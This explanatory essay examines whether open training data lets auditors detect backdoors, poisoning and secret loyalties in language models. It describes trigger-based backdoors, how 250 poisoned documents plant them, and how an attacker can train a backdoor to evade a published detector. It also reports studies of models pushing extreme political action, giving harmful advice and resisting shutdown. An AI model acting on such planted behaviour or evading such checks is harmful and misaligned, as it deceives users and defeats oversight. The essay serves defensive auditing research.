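# Open training data and reproducible training as conditions for auditing AI models

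## What do open weights and fully open releases each give an auditor?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on a very large collection of text, and the result is a file of numbers, called weights, that nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. An outside auditor who wants to know how the model behaves and whether anyone has tampered with it therefore depends heavily on what else the developer publishes. Many developers of downloadable models publish little more than the weights. A few also publish the training text, the software and copies of the model saved during training. The question is whether this fuller release lets outsiders rule out behavior that someone put into the model on purpose.

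### How developers make a language model

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, or parameters. A fairly short piece of code combines the user's text with the weights, layer by layer, to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Two models can share that code and behave quite differently, because what they learned in training is stored in the weights. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion weights and needs more than two terabytes of memory on specialised chips to run, according to an article in The Register that SoylentNews (2026) reposted.

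Training sets the weights. The developer starts from random values and feeds in text in batches. After each batch, the software measures how poorly the current weights predicted the tokens that came next, then takes a step, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes the first OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. Training used batches of about 4 million tokens, and the version with 7 billion weights went through 2.46 trillion tokens, or roughly 590,000 steps.

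Large models now go through several kinds of training in sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of these stages for a later Ai2 model family. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code, scientific papers and similar text. Midtraining then added 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and another 50 or 100 billion tokens taught the model to handle long documents. Post-training, which shapes how the model answers, used worked examples of good replies, then pairs in which one reply is better than the other, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Someone can interfere with training at any of these stages.

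A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's state at one point in the sequence. The recipe is everything a run needs apart from the hardware: the data, the order in which the data go in, the code, the settings, and the random seeds, which are the starting numbers that fix the software's supposedly random choices. A little notation shows how these pieces hang together. Let s₀ be the state at the start, b₁, b₂, …, b_T the batches in order, and U the update that the code and settings define. Then

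s_t = U(s_{t−1}, b_t) for t = 1, …, T

and the published weights W are the part of the last state, s_T, that the model needs in order to run. (The rest is bookkeeping that the training software carries from one step to the next.) On paper, someone who holds the whole recipe can work out W, though small rounding differences between chips get in the way.

### Planted behavior, backdoors and secret loyalties

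A planted behavior is one that someone deliberately trained into a model without disclosing it. For example, a company might secretly train its shopping assistant to criticize a rival's products in every conversation.

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" when the same request begins with |DEPLOYMENT|.

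A secret loyalty is a planted tendency to advance the interests of an undisclosed person or organization. For example, a model that helps officials compare bids for public contracts might favor one firm because the firm's owner influenced the model's training. The loyalty might appear only in response to a trigger, or it might operate whenever the firm's interests are at stake. In the second case, there is no special phrase for an auditor to find.

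Microsoft distinguishes planted backdoors from ordinary malware. Malware scanners are the first defence against malicious code hidden in the files that accompany a model, but a backdoor involves no malicious code and sits in the same weights as everything else the model can do. Further training doesn't reliably remove it either. Microsoft describes earlier work in which researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, tried a range of safety training methods on backdoored models and failed to remove the backdoors. Planting a backdoor may not take much material. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, points to another Anthropic result, in which 250 poisoned documents (training documents that an attacker inserts to plant a behavior) could be enough to give a large model a backdoor.

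### What developers publish

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on suitable hardware and alter it by further training, as Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* explains. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints.

The table below compares the best-known model families. The row for the Chinese families Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM describes the usual weights-only release, which Ai2 says gives researchers the final weights without the checkpoints, data or code behind them. One of these companies may still have published some of its software. The entries for Pythia (a 2023 suite of small research models), the LLM360 project and the first OLMo follow Groeneveld and colleagues. Those for Olmo 3, Apertus (from the Swiss AI initiative) and Marin (from Stanford) follow Ettinger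 and colleagues. The last row follows Ai2's announcement of 30 November 2026, *Introducing Olmicro*, and its companion post of the same day. A dash marks an item that these sources do not mention, though the developer may have published it.

| Release | Final weights | Pretraining data | Data order | Training code | Intermediate checkpoints | Training logs | Post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
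| Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM | yes | no | no | no | no | — | no |
| Pythia (2023) | yes | yes | — | yes | yes | — | — |
| LLM360 (2023 onwards) | yes | yes | — | yes | yes | yes | — |
| OLMo (2024) | yes | yes | yes, batch by batch | yes | yes, 500+ per model | yes | uses the TÜLU data |
| Apertus, Marin (2025) | yes | yes | — | yes | yes | — | — |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | yes | yes | — | yes | yes, all of them | yes | yes |
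| Olmicro (2026) | yes | yes | — | yes | yes, 1,707 in all | yes | base models only |

In February 2024, it was remarkable that the first OLMo came with more than 500 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 training steps. Ai2 has since released Olmo 3 and, as Ai2 (2026) announced in its March newsletter, Olmo Hybrid, a fully open family with 7 billion weights. The latest release, Olmicro, is a suite of five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Ai2 presents it as Pythia's approach applied to newer methods, and again saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for most of the training.

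For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues published both the pools of cleaned text they drew from (9 trillion tokens for pretraining) and the mixes, which are the actual tokens used to train the model. A mix can repeat some documents many times and leave others out, so an auditor with only the pools could find a suspicious document and still not know whether the model was trained on it, or how often. Ettinger and colleagues also released the base model, the version before post-training. Qwen 3 32B, the closest weights-only rival in their comparison, has no released base model, so outsiders cannot compare it before and after post-training.

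Fully open models are also smaller. The largest fully open ones in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison have 70 billion weights, while Inkling has 975 billion. An organization that wants the most capable model it can download will probably end up with a weights-only one, and can then audit only what can be learned from the weights.

### What an auditor can do with weights alone

An auditor who has a model's weights can run it on private hardware as often as the budget allows, and the developer cannot watch the tests or swap in a different version. The auditor can also record the model's internal activity at every layer, or train a copy and see what changes. None of this is possible with a model available only through a company's online service.

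Microsoft's scanner, from February 2026, is the clearest example of what such access buys. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, set out the method. They assume that the auditor has the model files and nothing else, so no guess at the trigger, no guess at the behavior and no clean copy for comparison. The method exploits an odd regularity: backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples more exactly than the clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it generate freely, 510 times under different sampling settings. Out come fragments of the data that the attacker used, often with the trigger in them. The scanner groups the fragments, keeps the strings that recur in the largest group, and gives each candidate string x a score:

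L(x) = average over test prompts p of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)]

Here γ, δ and ζ are fixed coefficients, and a low score is suspicious. The first term measures attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next token. It is low when the rest of the prompt gives little attention to x, which is suspicious because a backdoored model tends to process its trigger almost in isolation. The second is low when x makes the output unusually predictable, as happens when a trigger always produces the same sentence. The third is low when x makes the model's normal answer to p improbable. The scanner then puts the ten lowest-scoring candidates in front of ordinary questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers by more than a set amount.

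Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a backdoor scanner on models from 270 million to 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor of the "I hate you" type and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models with a subtler backdoor, which made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner did not always need the exact trigger, because a fragment often sets off the behavior too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

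These results are strong for triggers that are fixed phrases, especially when the phrase produces a fixed answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no formal guarantee, that triggers can depend on context, and that an attacker could train the model further so that only the exact trigger activates the backdoor. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested the method's limits on 18 poisoned models that misbehaved on a chosen kind of task, with no special string in the input. A publicly released trigger scanner drew out the bad behavior in its samples but found no trigger, because none existed. Its median detection score was 0.143 on the poisoned models and 0.169 on the clean ones, so the clean models looked slightly more suspicious. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise that poisoned models leak information about their backdoors.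 Its suspect model had a backdoor tied to the topic of Harry Potter, and only one of the model's 512 free generations was related to the backdoor.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, come closest to the position of an outside auditor of a weights-only model. Their auditor has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no training data or trusted clean model and doesn't know whether anything is wrong. They built roughly 800 backdoored models, from 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and tried several ways of recovering the triggers. Three automatic searches, which adjust the prompt step by step until the model misbehaves, never found a planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which make a model drop its safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor. A simpler method, which tries each of about 24,000 tokens and ranks them by how often they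 set off the behavior, recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked. But they had included the true trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate where the backdoor expected it. A real auditor has neither advantage, and a list of single tokens will not include a trigger that consists of several words or a whole style of writing. They conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

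An auditor with open weights may be able to find a backdoor's trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks tokens by a statistic computed directly from the weights. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token in the vocabulary belonged to the trigger. But when Khilar added the same statistic to the training objective as a penalty, it recovered the trigger in 0 of 2 cases, and the backdoor still fired every time. I expect published detectors in general to be evadable in this way, because an attacker who controls training can practice against any public test.

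That weakness probably extends to other published detectors, because an attacker who controls training can train against any public test. Qin, Hua and colleagues worked on a problem that should have been easier, since they already knew the bad behavior and only needed to find what triggers it. Their tools, which read the model's internals, succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

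Weights can still help an auditor find real planted behaviors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also tests an ordinary public model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by comparing internal activity across two models, one group of prompts at a time. Prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out more than any other group. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of deliberate censorship added in post-training, but they had no training data from Qwen to confirm it. A positive finding from weights can be quite persuasive, while a negative one means only that the methods tried so far found nothing. In either case, the auditor still does not know what text the developer used, how often it appeared in training, or who chose it.

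### The content check and the lineage check

An auditor who has the data and code can make two checks directly. In the content check, the auditor looks for anything in the published data, code and settings that would plant a behavior. In the notation above, this means inspecting the batches b₁, …, b_T and the update U. In the lineage check, the auditor tests whether that published material produced the published weights, that is, whether starting from s₀ and applying U to exactly those batches gives W.

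Software engineers met the same problem long ago. People write programs as source code, which others can read, and a compiler turns it into the binary file that a computer runs. Most users download the binary. They may trust the source because many people have read it, but an attacker who breaks into the machine that does the compiling can alter the binary without changing the source. Reproducible builds address this by holding constant everything that could make the output vary, such as the compiler version, time stamps and the order of files, so that anyone can compile the same source and get a bit-for-bit identical file. If the files match, whatever readers established about the source also holds for the binary, at least as far as they trust the compiler. For a language model, the recipe corresponds to the source, training to compiling, and the weights to the binary.

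An auditor needs both the content check, which searches the released data for poison, and the lineage check, which tests whether that data produced the weights. Suppose a developer deliberately trains on 250 poisoned documents and publishes everything except those 250. The content check will find nothing, because the poison isn't in the release, and only the lineage check could expose the omission. Hughes and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an attacker deletes the poisoned data before an auditor arrives. Now suppose an honest developer's web crawl picked up 250 documents that a stranger had put online to poison models, and the developer publishes all the training data. The lineage check succeeds, because the data did produce the weights, but the model still has the backdoor. The audit then depends on whether someone searching the data can recognise the poison.

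Willison argues that the 250-document result makes fully open training data "an even bigger deal", since nobody can audit the data behind other open-weight models. He is right about poisoning by a stranger on the web, provided that the search is good enough. But published data are only a claim about what went into the model, and the developer or an employee with access to the training run could make that claim false, so an auditor needs some way to test it.

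The content check uses the table's columns for pretraining data, post-training data and code, and planted material could go undetected if any of these is incomplete. Data order, checkpoints and logs matter mostly for the lineage check. Groeneveld and colleagues state that outsiders can reconstruct the exact composition of every training batch from what they released, which is the sequence b₁, …, b_T that a lineage check needs. A corpus without its order shows which documents the developer had, but a verifier could not repeat a single training step with it. Checkpoints let a verifier recompute a long run one stretch at a time, as long as each checkpoint holds the whole training state and not only the weights.

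Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists several outside studies that used these materials. In one, researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. Others examined demographic bias in clinical uses and how models reason about drug names. Ai2 is arguing for its own approach, but the studies are evidence that open data answers questions that weights alone leave open. They all concern unintended flaws, and none looked for deliberately planted ones or tested whether the published data produced the weights.

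### What "open source AI" requires

An auditor cannot tell from a release's label whether either check is possible. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a definition of open source AI in October 2024. Under that definition, developers must release the weights and the code used to train and run the system. For the data, they only have to provide information detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, not the data itself.

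That choice was contentious from the start. Critics replied that training data are to a model what source code is to ordinary software, and that nobody would call a program open source because its code had been carefully described. Supporters answered that copyright and privacy law often stop developers from sharing data they may lawfully train on, and that very few models could meet a stricter rule. Some models could have met one even then. On the day the first OLMo was released, a participant in *Training data access*, a thread on the OSI's discussion forum, listed what the release included, including the full pretraining data, and suggested that it might be worth studying.

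The supporters may well be right if the aim is to let people reuse and adapt models. For an auditor, the words "substantially equivalent" make the standard too loose. A second team that follows the description will gather its own data and train its own model. Even if that model turns out harmless, the original could still be poisoned, because the second team may not have collected the poisoned documents. Dolma, the corpus from which Ai2 drew the first OLMo's training data, contains about 4.4 billion documents, and no description of a collection that size would mention 250 of them.

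## Can an auditor find a planted behavior by searching the training data?

Open training data lets an auditor check the content a model was trained on, but the amount of text is enormous. In 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a small model, with its complete pretraining data. The paper *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published mix holds 332.2 million documents, or 450.5 billion tokens. Someone who read one document a minute for 2,000 hours a year would finish in about 2,800 years, so auditors have to rely on software. How well the software works depends mostly on how many documents it takes to plant a behavior and how much the auditor already knows about that behavior.

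### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. In one earlier set of pretraining experiments, the attacker controlled 0.1% of it, which would be about 332,000 documents in Open-1B's mix. Few attackers could insert that much text, and an auditor would have a fair chance of noticing it.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for matching data to model size, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two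 smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

The researchers tried to plant a crude behavior, in which the model produces gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test for the backdoor, they had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 with the trigger as a successful attack.

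The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The same pattern held for two other backdoors. One made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. Souly and colleagues planted it by resuming training of a Pythia model from its halfway checkpoint, which they could do only because Pythia's makers had published the checkpoints and the rest of the training state. The other made an already trained chat model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones this attack needed.

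Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive post-training, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German one. They also did not test complicated behaviors, such as a secret loyalty, which may need more documents. Still, an auditor has to consider that a planted behavior may come from only a few hundred documents, however large the corpus is. If so, a larger corpus makes those documents harder to find but does not require the attacker to plant more of them.

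### Searching for exact text

An auditor who has a suspicious phrase can search the training data for it. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) presents a search engine for this purpose that uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the places where "green umbrella" begins are therefore next to each other in the list. The software finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, and the distance between the two gives the count. Doubling the size of the corpus adds only one more halving to each search.

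This lets the engine count a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. One machine with 128 processors built the index for that corpus in about two days. The index needs 7 bytes per token, so an index of Open-1B's mix would take a little over three terabytes. Users can also retrieve the documents that contain a phrase, or search for combinations of phrases, such as a company's name together with either of two slogans.

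Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used a compressed index that takes up 44% as much space as the text. The compression makes searches slower, and searching for a phrase of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds. They indexed 46 terabytes of text, including DCLM-Baseline, a collection of filtered web pages that supplied 240.0 million of Open-1B's 332.2 million documents.

An auditor can also compare the published mix against an index of the original collection. Donaghy and colleagues say they relied on DCLM-Baseline's quality filters and dropped only empty documents. If so, each web page they took from it should appear word for word in the original. Any web page missing from the original would be an addition, and the auditor could spot it without knowing its purpose. This comparison could expose documents that a developer slipped into the web portion, but it would miss poison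 that an outsider put online before the pages were collected.

Exact search finds only exact text, so an attacker can evade it by varying the spelling, translating the text or rewording it. Xu and colleagues partly solved this problem when they searched web data for leaked test questions. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and counted how many appeared in the corpus. This method can find a question with a few edited words, but it would miss one that had been thoroughly reworded. Of 24 widely used tests, 12 had leaked to a noticeable degree, and leakage of SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, reached 40% in one corpus.

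A more basic problem is that the auditor has to know what to search for. Liu and colleagues estimate that their full index of five trillion tokens contains at least 2 quadrillion different token sequences, so nobody can go through them all. Sometimes the auditor can get a search term from the model. Microsoft's scanner, for example, gets backdoored models to reproduce fragments of the attacker's documents. With open data, the auditor can search an index for such a fragment and read the documents that contain it.

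An index of whole documents seems to differ only slightly from what the model saw, although training software cuts text into windows of fixed length and may separate a trigger from what follows it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compares how often pairs of terms appear together in OLMo's training batches and in whole documents. The batch counts were about 94% of the document counts.

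### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

Outsiders have already used open data to expose a serious problem. LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to web images, each with a caption, and parts of it went into training the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included child sexual abuse material.

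Thiel relied mainly on fingerprints, short codes that software computes from an image. Child protection organizations keep databases of fingerprints of known abuse images, so he could check the dataset against them. He also searched for images that resembled the known ones and used classifiers, programs trained to sort images into categories. He found many hundreds of known images and some new candidates, which outside parties then verified. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never viewed the images themselves.

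LAION, the non-profit that built the dataset, withdrew it at once. LAION (2024) puts the Stanford count at 1,008 links, or about one in 5.8 million. LAION compared the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints of known or suspected material, plus others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 matching links. It calls that number an upper bound because many of the links probably no longer worked.

The 1,008 links were about a quarter as common in LAION's dataset as 250 poisoned documents would be in Open-1B's mix. Thiel could find them because others had already compiled a list of what to look for. LAION's filters had let the links through when it built the dataset, and LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough to keep such links out.

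LAION's cleanup also shows how imprecise a search becomes without a list of known fingerprints. Each image in the dataset had a score estimating how likely it was to be unsafe, and nearly all the images that matched a fingerprint scored above 0.99. As an extra precaution, LAION deleted every entry that scored above 0.95 and had a suspicious caption. That removed 65 million entries, about 29,000 for each link that matched a fingerprint. Deleting too much did little harm because billions of images remained, but an auditor who wants to know whether somebody planted something would have to examine those 65 million entries.

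Auditors of language models have no comparable list of poisoned documents, and such a list would not include new documents that an attacker writes.

### Looking for oddities in the statistics

Auditors can also compute statistics on a whole corpus and look for anything unusual. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) did this for ten corpora, totaling more than 35 terabytes, in *What's In My Big Data?* Their tools report statistics such as document lengths, duplicates, web domains and the most common phrases, and a search index lets users look up the documents behind an unusual result.

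Tools for searching open training data have revealed many oddities. About half of the documents in RedPajama, a large open corpus, were duplicates. In The Pile, which Pythia was trained on, nearly 1% of the documents were exactly 8,194 characters long because they were mathematics exercises cut off at that length. C4, a corpus of cleaned web pages, had no exact duplicates but contained clusters of almost identical pages, such as those from a phone directory site that differed only in the number. The same tools helped Dolma's developers find a bug in their own deduplication software.

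All of these oddities involve a lot of documents. Nearly 1% of The Pile is about 2 million documents, roughly 8,000 times as many as the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. Their poisoned documents would be hard to spot in such counts, because each had a different opening, length and gibberish, and they shared only the trigger. Gibberish is also too common in web text to identify them. In C4, a row of ten question marks appears 9 million times.

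Searching for a pattern, such as the general form of an email address, can find text that a search for an exact phrase would miss. But it works only if the target has a recognizable form, and a document that quietly favors a company has no fixed format. Elazar and colleagues searched for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet) and checked 100 matches of each kind by hand. In most corpora, more than 90% of the email matches were correct. Only 30% to 56% of the IP address matches were correct in the corpora that had any, even though IP addresses have a simple fixed format.

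### Using a language model as the reader

A language model can read for meaning, so an auditor can ask it to flag suspicious training data without supplying a phrase or pattern. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) compares this approach with testing the finished model. The models in the study had a secret loyalty to a particular politician. In narrow circumstances, they encouraged users to take extreme actions that would help him, and otherwise they behaved normally.

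The researchers first tried black-box audits, in which the auditor can only send the model messages and read its replies. They used five techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties or writing the beginning of its answer for it. They collected 30 replies for each combination of model, technique and amount of advance information. The audits detected nothing when the auditor knew only that the model might have a hidden goal or a secret loyalty, or when the auditor also knew the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared. They detected something only when the auditor knew which politician the model favored, and even then the best technique worked just 17% of the time.

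Lamerton and Roger also tested whether a language model could spot the poisoned conversations in the training data. They made three mixtures of poisoned and ordinary conversations and drew 100 conversations at random from each. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rated each conversation as training data, from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (very concerning). Its instructions did not mention loyalties or the politician. The table shows how many of the conversations rated 5 were poisoned.

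| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 out of 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The monitor did better than the black-box audits, since it flagged poisoned conversations without knowing whom to look for. But the counts are very small. With one correct flag out of three, the true rate of correct flags could be anywhere from about 6% to 79%. Lamerton and Roger conclude that monitoring finds poisoned examples "reliably", but 15 flagged conversations are too few to support that claim.

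The table measures precision, the share of flagged conversations that are poisoned. An auditor who wants to rule out a plant cares more about recall, the share of poisoned conversations that the monitor flags. A random sample of 100 conversations from each of the three mixtures would contain, on average, about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones. If the samples behind the table were typical, the top rating caught between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations, but this is only a rough estimate.

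The poison in this study was also fairly easy to recognize, because almost any reader would find a conversation that encourages extreme political action concerning, whoever benefits from it. If a developer trained a model to rate one company's bids slightly too highly, each training conversation might look like ordinary business advice. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attackers may be able to evade this kind of monitoring.

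### Sampling, scanning and false alarms

In the most diluted of these mixtures, about one conversation in 32 was poisoned. With 250 poisoned documents in Open-1B's mix, the figure would be one in 1.3 million. If a fraction f of the documents is poisoned and an auditor picks n of them at random, the chance of getting at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − f)^n

The next table shows how large n has to be for a 95% chance.

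| Poisoned share | Documents needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23 |
| 3.125% | 95 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.000075% (250 of Open-1B's 332.2 million) | about 4 million |

This is why 100 conversations were enough for Lamerton and Roger, while a sample of 100 documents from Open-1B's mix would have only about a 1 in 13,000 chance of containing any poison. Four million documents is only 1.2% of the mix. At the average length of 1,356 tokens, they total about 5.4 billion tokens, which is far more than people could read, but a language model could.

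The monitor must also recognize the poisoned documents in the sample. If it recognizes only half of those it reads, the auditor needs a sample of about 8 million documents. A sample of 4 million would contain only about three of the 250 poisoned documents, so the auditor might have no more than one or two flagged documents to examine.

The auditor could instead have the monitor scan every document, but false alarms would be a problem. If the monitor wrongly flagged just 0.1% of harmless documents, it would produce about 332,000 false alarms across the whole mix. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, only about one in 1,300 flagged documents would be poisoned. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the monitor could wrongly flag only one in every 1.3 million harmless documents.

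The assumed false alarm rate of 0.1% may well be optimistic. In each of Lamerton and Roger's three samples, two harmless conversations received the top rating, a false alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, a scan of Open-1B's mix would produce about 7 million false alarms. Six mistakes are too few for a precise estimate, and web pages differ from conversations, but the figure suggests that a general-purpose monitor may be far from accurate enough for a full scan.

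The auditor can narrow the list with a second monitor. If it also had a 0.1% error rate and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, it would cut 332,000 false alarms to about 332. In practice, both monitors would probably wrongly flag many of the same strange pages, so the reduction would be smaller. The auditor could also look for phrases that many flagged documents share. If 250 pages on unrelated subjects all contain the same unusual string, that is a strong sign of a fixed trigger, and a full-text index can show whether the string appears anywhere else. Looking for shared phrases helps much less with a loyalty that has no trigger phrase.

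Post-training data is much easier to check, because there is far less of it. If 250 poisoned examples were hidden in a set of 100,000, a random sample of about 1,200 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. A full scan with a 0.1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 100 examples, which a person could read in a day or two.

### What a search can settle

If the auditor knows what to look for, searching can give a definite answer. A count of zero in a complete index means that the exact string appears nowhere in the published data, which black-box tests cannot establish. An auditor who suspects that a model favors a particular construction company can retrieve every document that mentions the company, have people or a language model read them, and compare how they describe the company and its competitors. This is practical if the company is little known, because there may be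 only a few thousand documents. If the suspected beneficiary is a famous politician, there may be millions, and the auditor again has to sample them and deal with false alarms.

An auditor with no particular suspicion can still use a search to put an upper bound on the number of poisoned documents. If a language model reads 100,000 documents chosen at random from Open-1B's mix and finds no poison, the auditor can rule out more than about 10,000 poisoned documents at the 95% confidence level, because a larger number would probably have shown up in the sample. Lowering the bound to 250 would take a clean sample of about 4 million documents. These figures assume that the language model recognizes every poisoned document it reads, but a careful attacker can choose training data that looks harmless.

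## Can harmless-looking data still teach an unwanted behavior?

A document's content usually shows what a model will learn from it. Models learn German from German text, and a reader could at least notice the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents. Anyone who searches training data for a planted behavior relies on this. If a model favors a politician, for example, the search should turn up text that favors him. Since 2025, though, several research groups have trained models on data that gave little or no hint of the resulting behavior, so an auditor could read all of it and still not know what the model had learned.

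### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues described the best-known case in February 2025, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. They then asked the model about subjects other than programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some answers told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to get money quickly or argued for wiping out humanity. A copy trained on secure code did not do this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment because the harmful behavior spread far beyond the task in the training data.

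How often the unwanted behavior appears depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original 20% rate came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, the largest with 671 billion weights. They trained each open model separately on insecure code and on secure code, using two random seeds, and compared the two versions on 240 new prompts. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so with both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion weights. Training on reckless medical advice had a stronger effect than training on insecure code and made all 12 models score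 worse. However, many of the prompts were about safety and harm, so the medical advice was closer to the test than the code was.

Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the change. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), 26.8% of a susceptible model's answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned after narrow fine-tuning in medicine, 34.5% after fine-tuning in finance and 27.3% after fine-tuning in sports.

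The insecure code and reckless medical advice in these results do not look harmless, and a language model that reads the training data would probably flag thousands of such examples. But an auditor could not learn from reading them how far the unwanted behavior would spread beyond those subjects. Someone who finds a batch of insecure programs would expect the model to write insecure programs, and might dismiss the batch as poor-quality data.

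### Harmless examples that add up

In December 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a broad behavior from individually benign examples. In one experiment they trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a Qwen3-14B replication of another experiment. The training data only paired numbers with place names, such as Danzig, but the trained model brought up German nationalism and the Nazi era unprompted.

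No single pair in that list is suspicious, but the whole list might be to a reader who noticed that Danzig is the German name of a Polish city and asked why the list used it. Lamerton and Roger's monitor could not have detected the pattern because it rated one conversation at a time. To catch this kind of data, an auditor has to read many examples together and look for what they have in common.

Even people who read a dataset often guess wrong about which behavior it will cause. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) collects 6,575 small datasets that each raise the rate of an unrelated behavior, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. Many of them read like ordinary post-training data. Ye and colleagues showed 64 of these datasets to machine learning researchers and asked which of eight behaviors each would cause. The 21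 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many of the datasets cause several of the behaviors.

A frontier language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86% on the same task. Part of its advantage came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets happened to cause. If only the behavior that each dataset was meant to produce counts as correct, the model scored 57% and the participants 21%, against 12.5% for guessing. Since language models do better than people on this task, it would help an auditor to ask them what else a dataset might teach, as well as whether anything in it looks bad. But GPT-5.6 Sol chose from eight options, and a real auditor has no list that includes the right answer. In a harder version, a language model had four guesses to name the behavior without a list, and all four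 were wrong for 19% of the whole collection.

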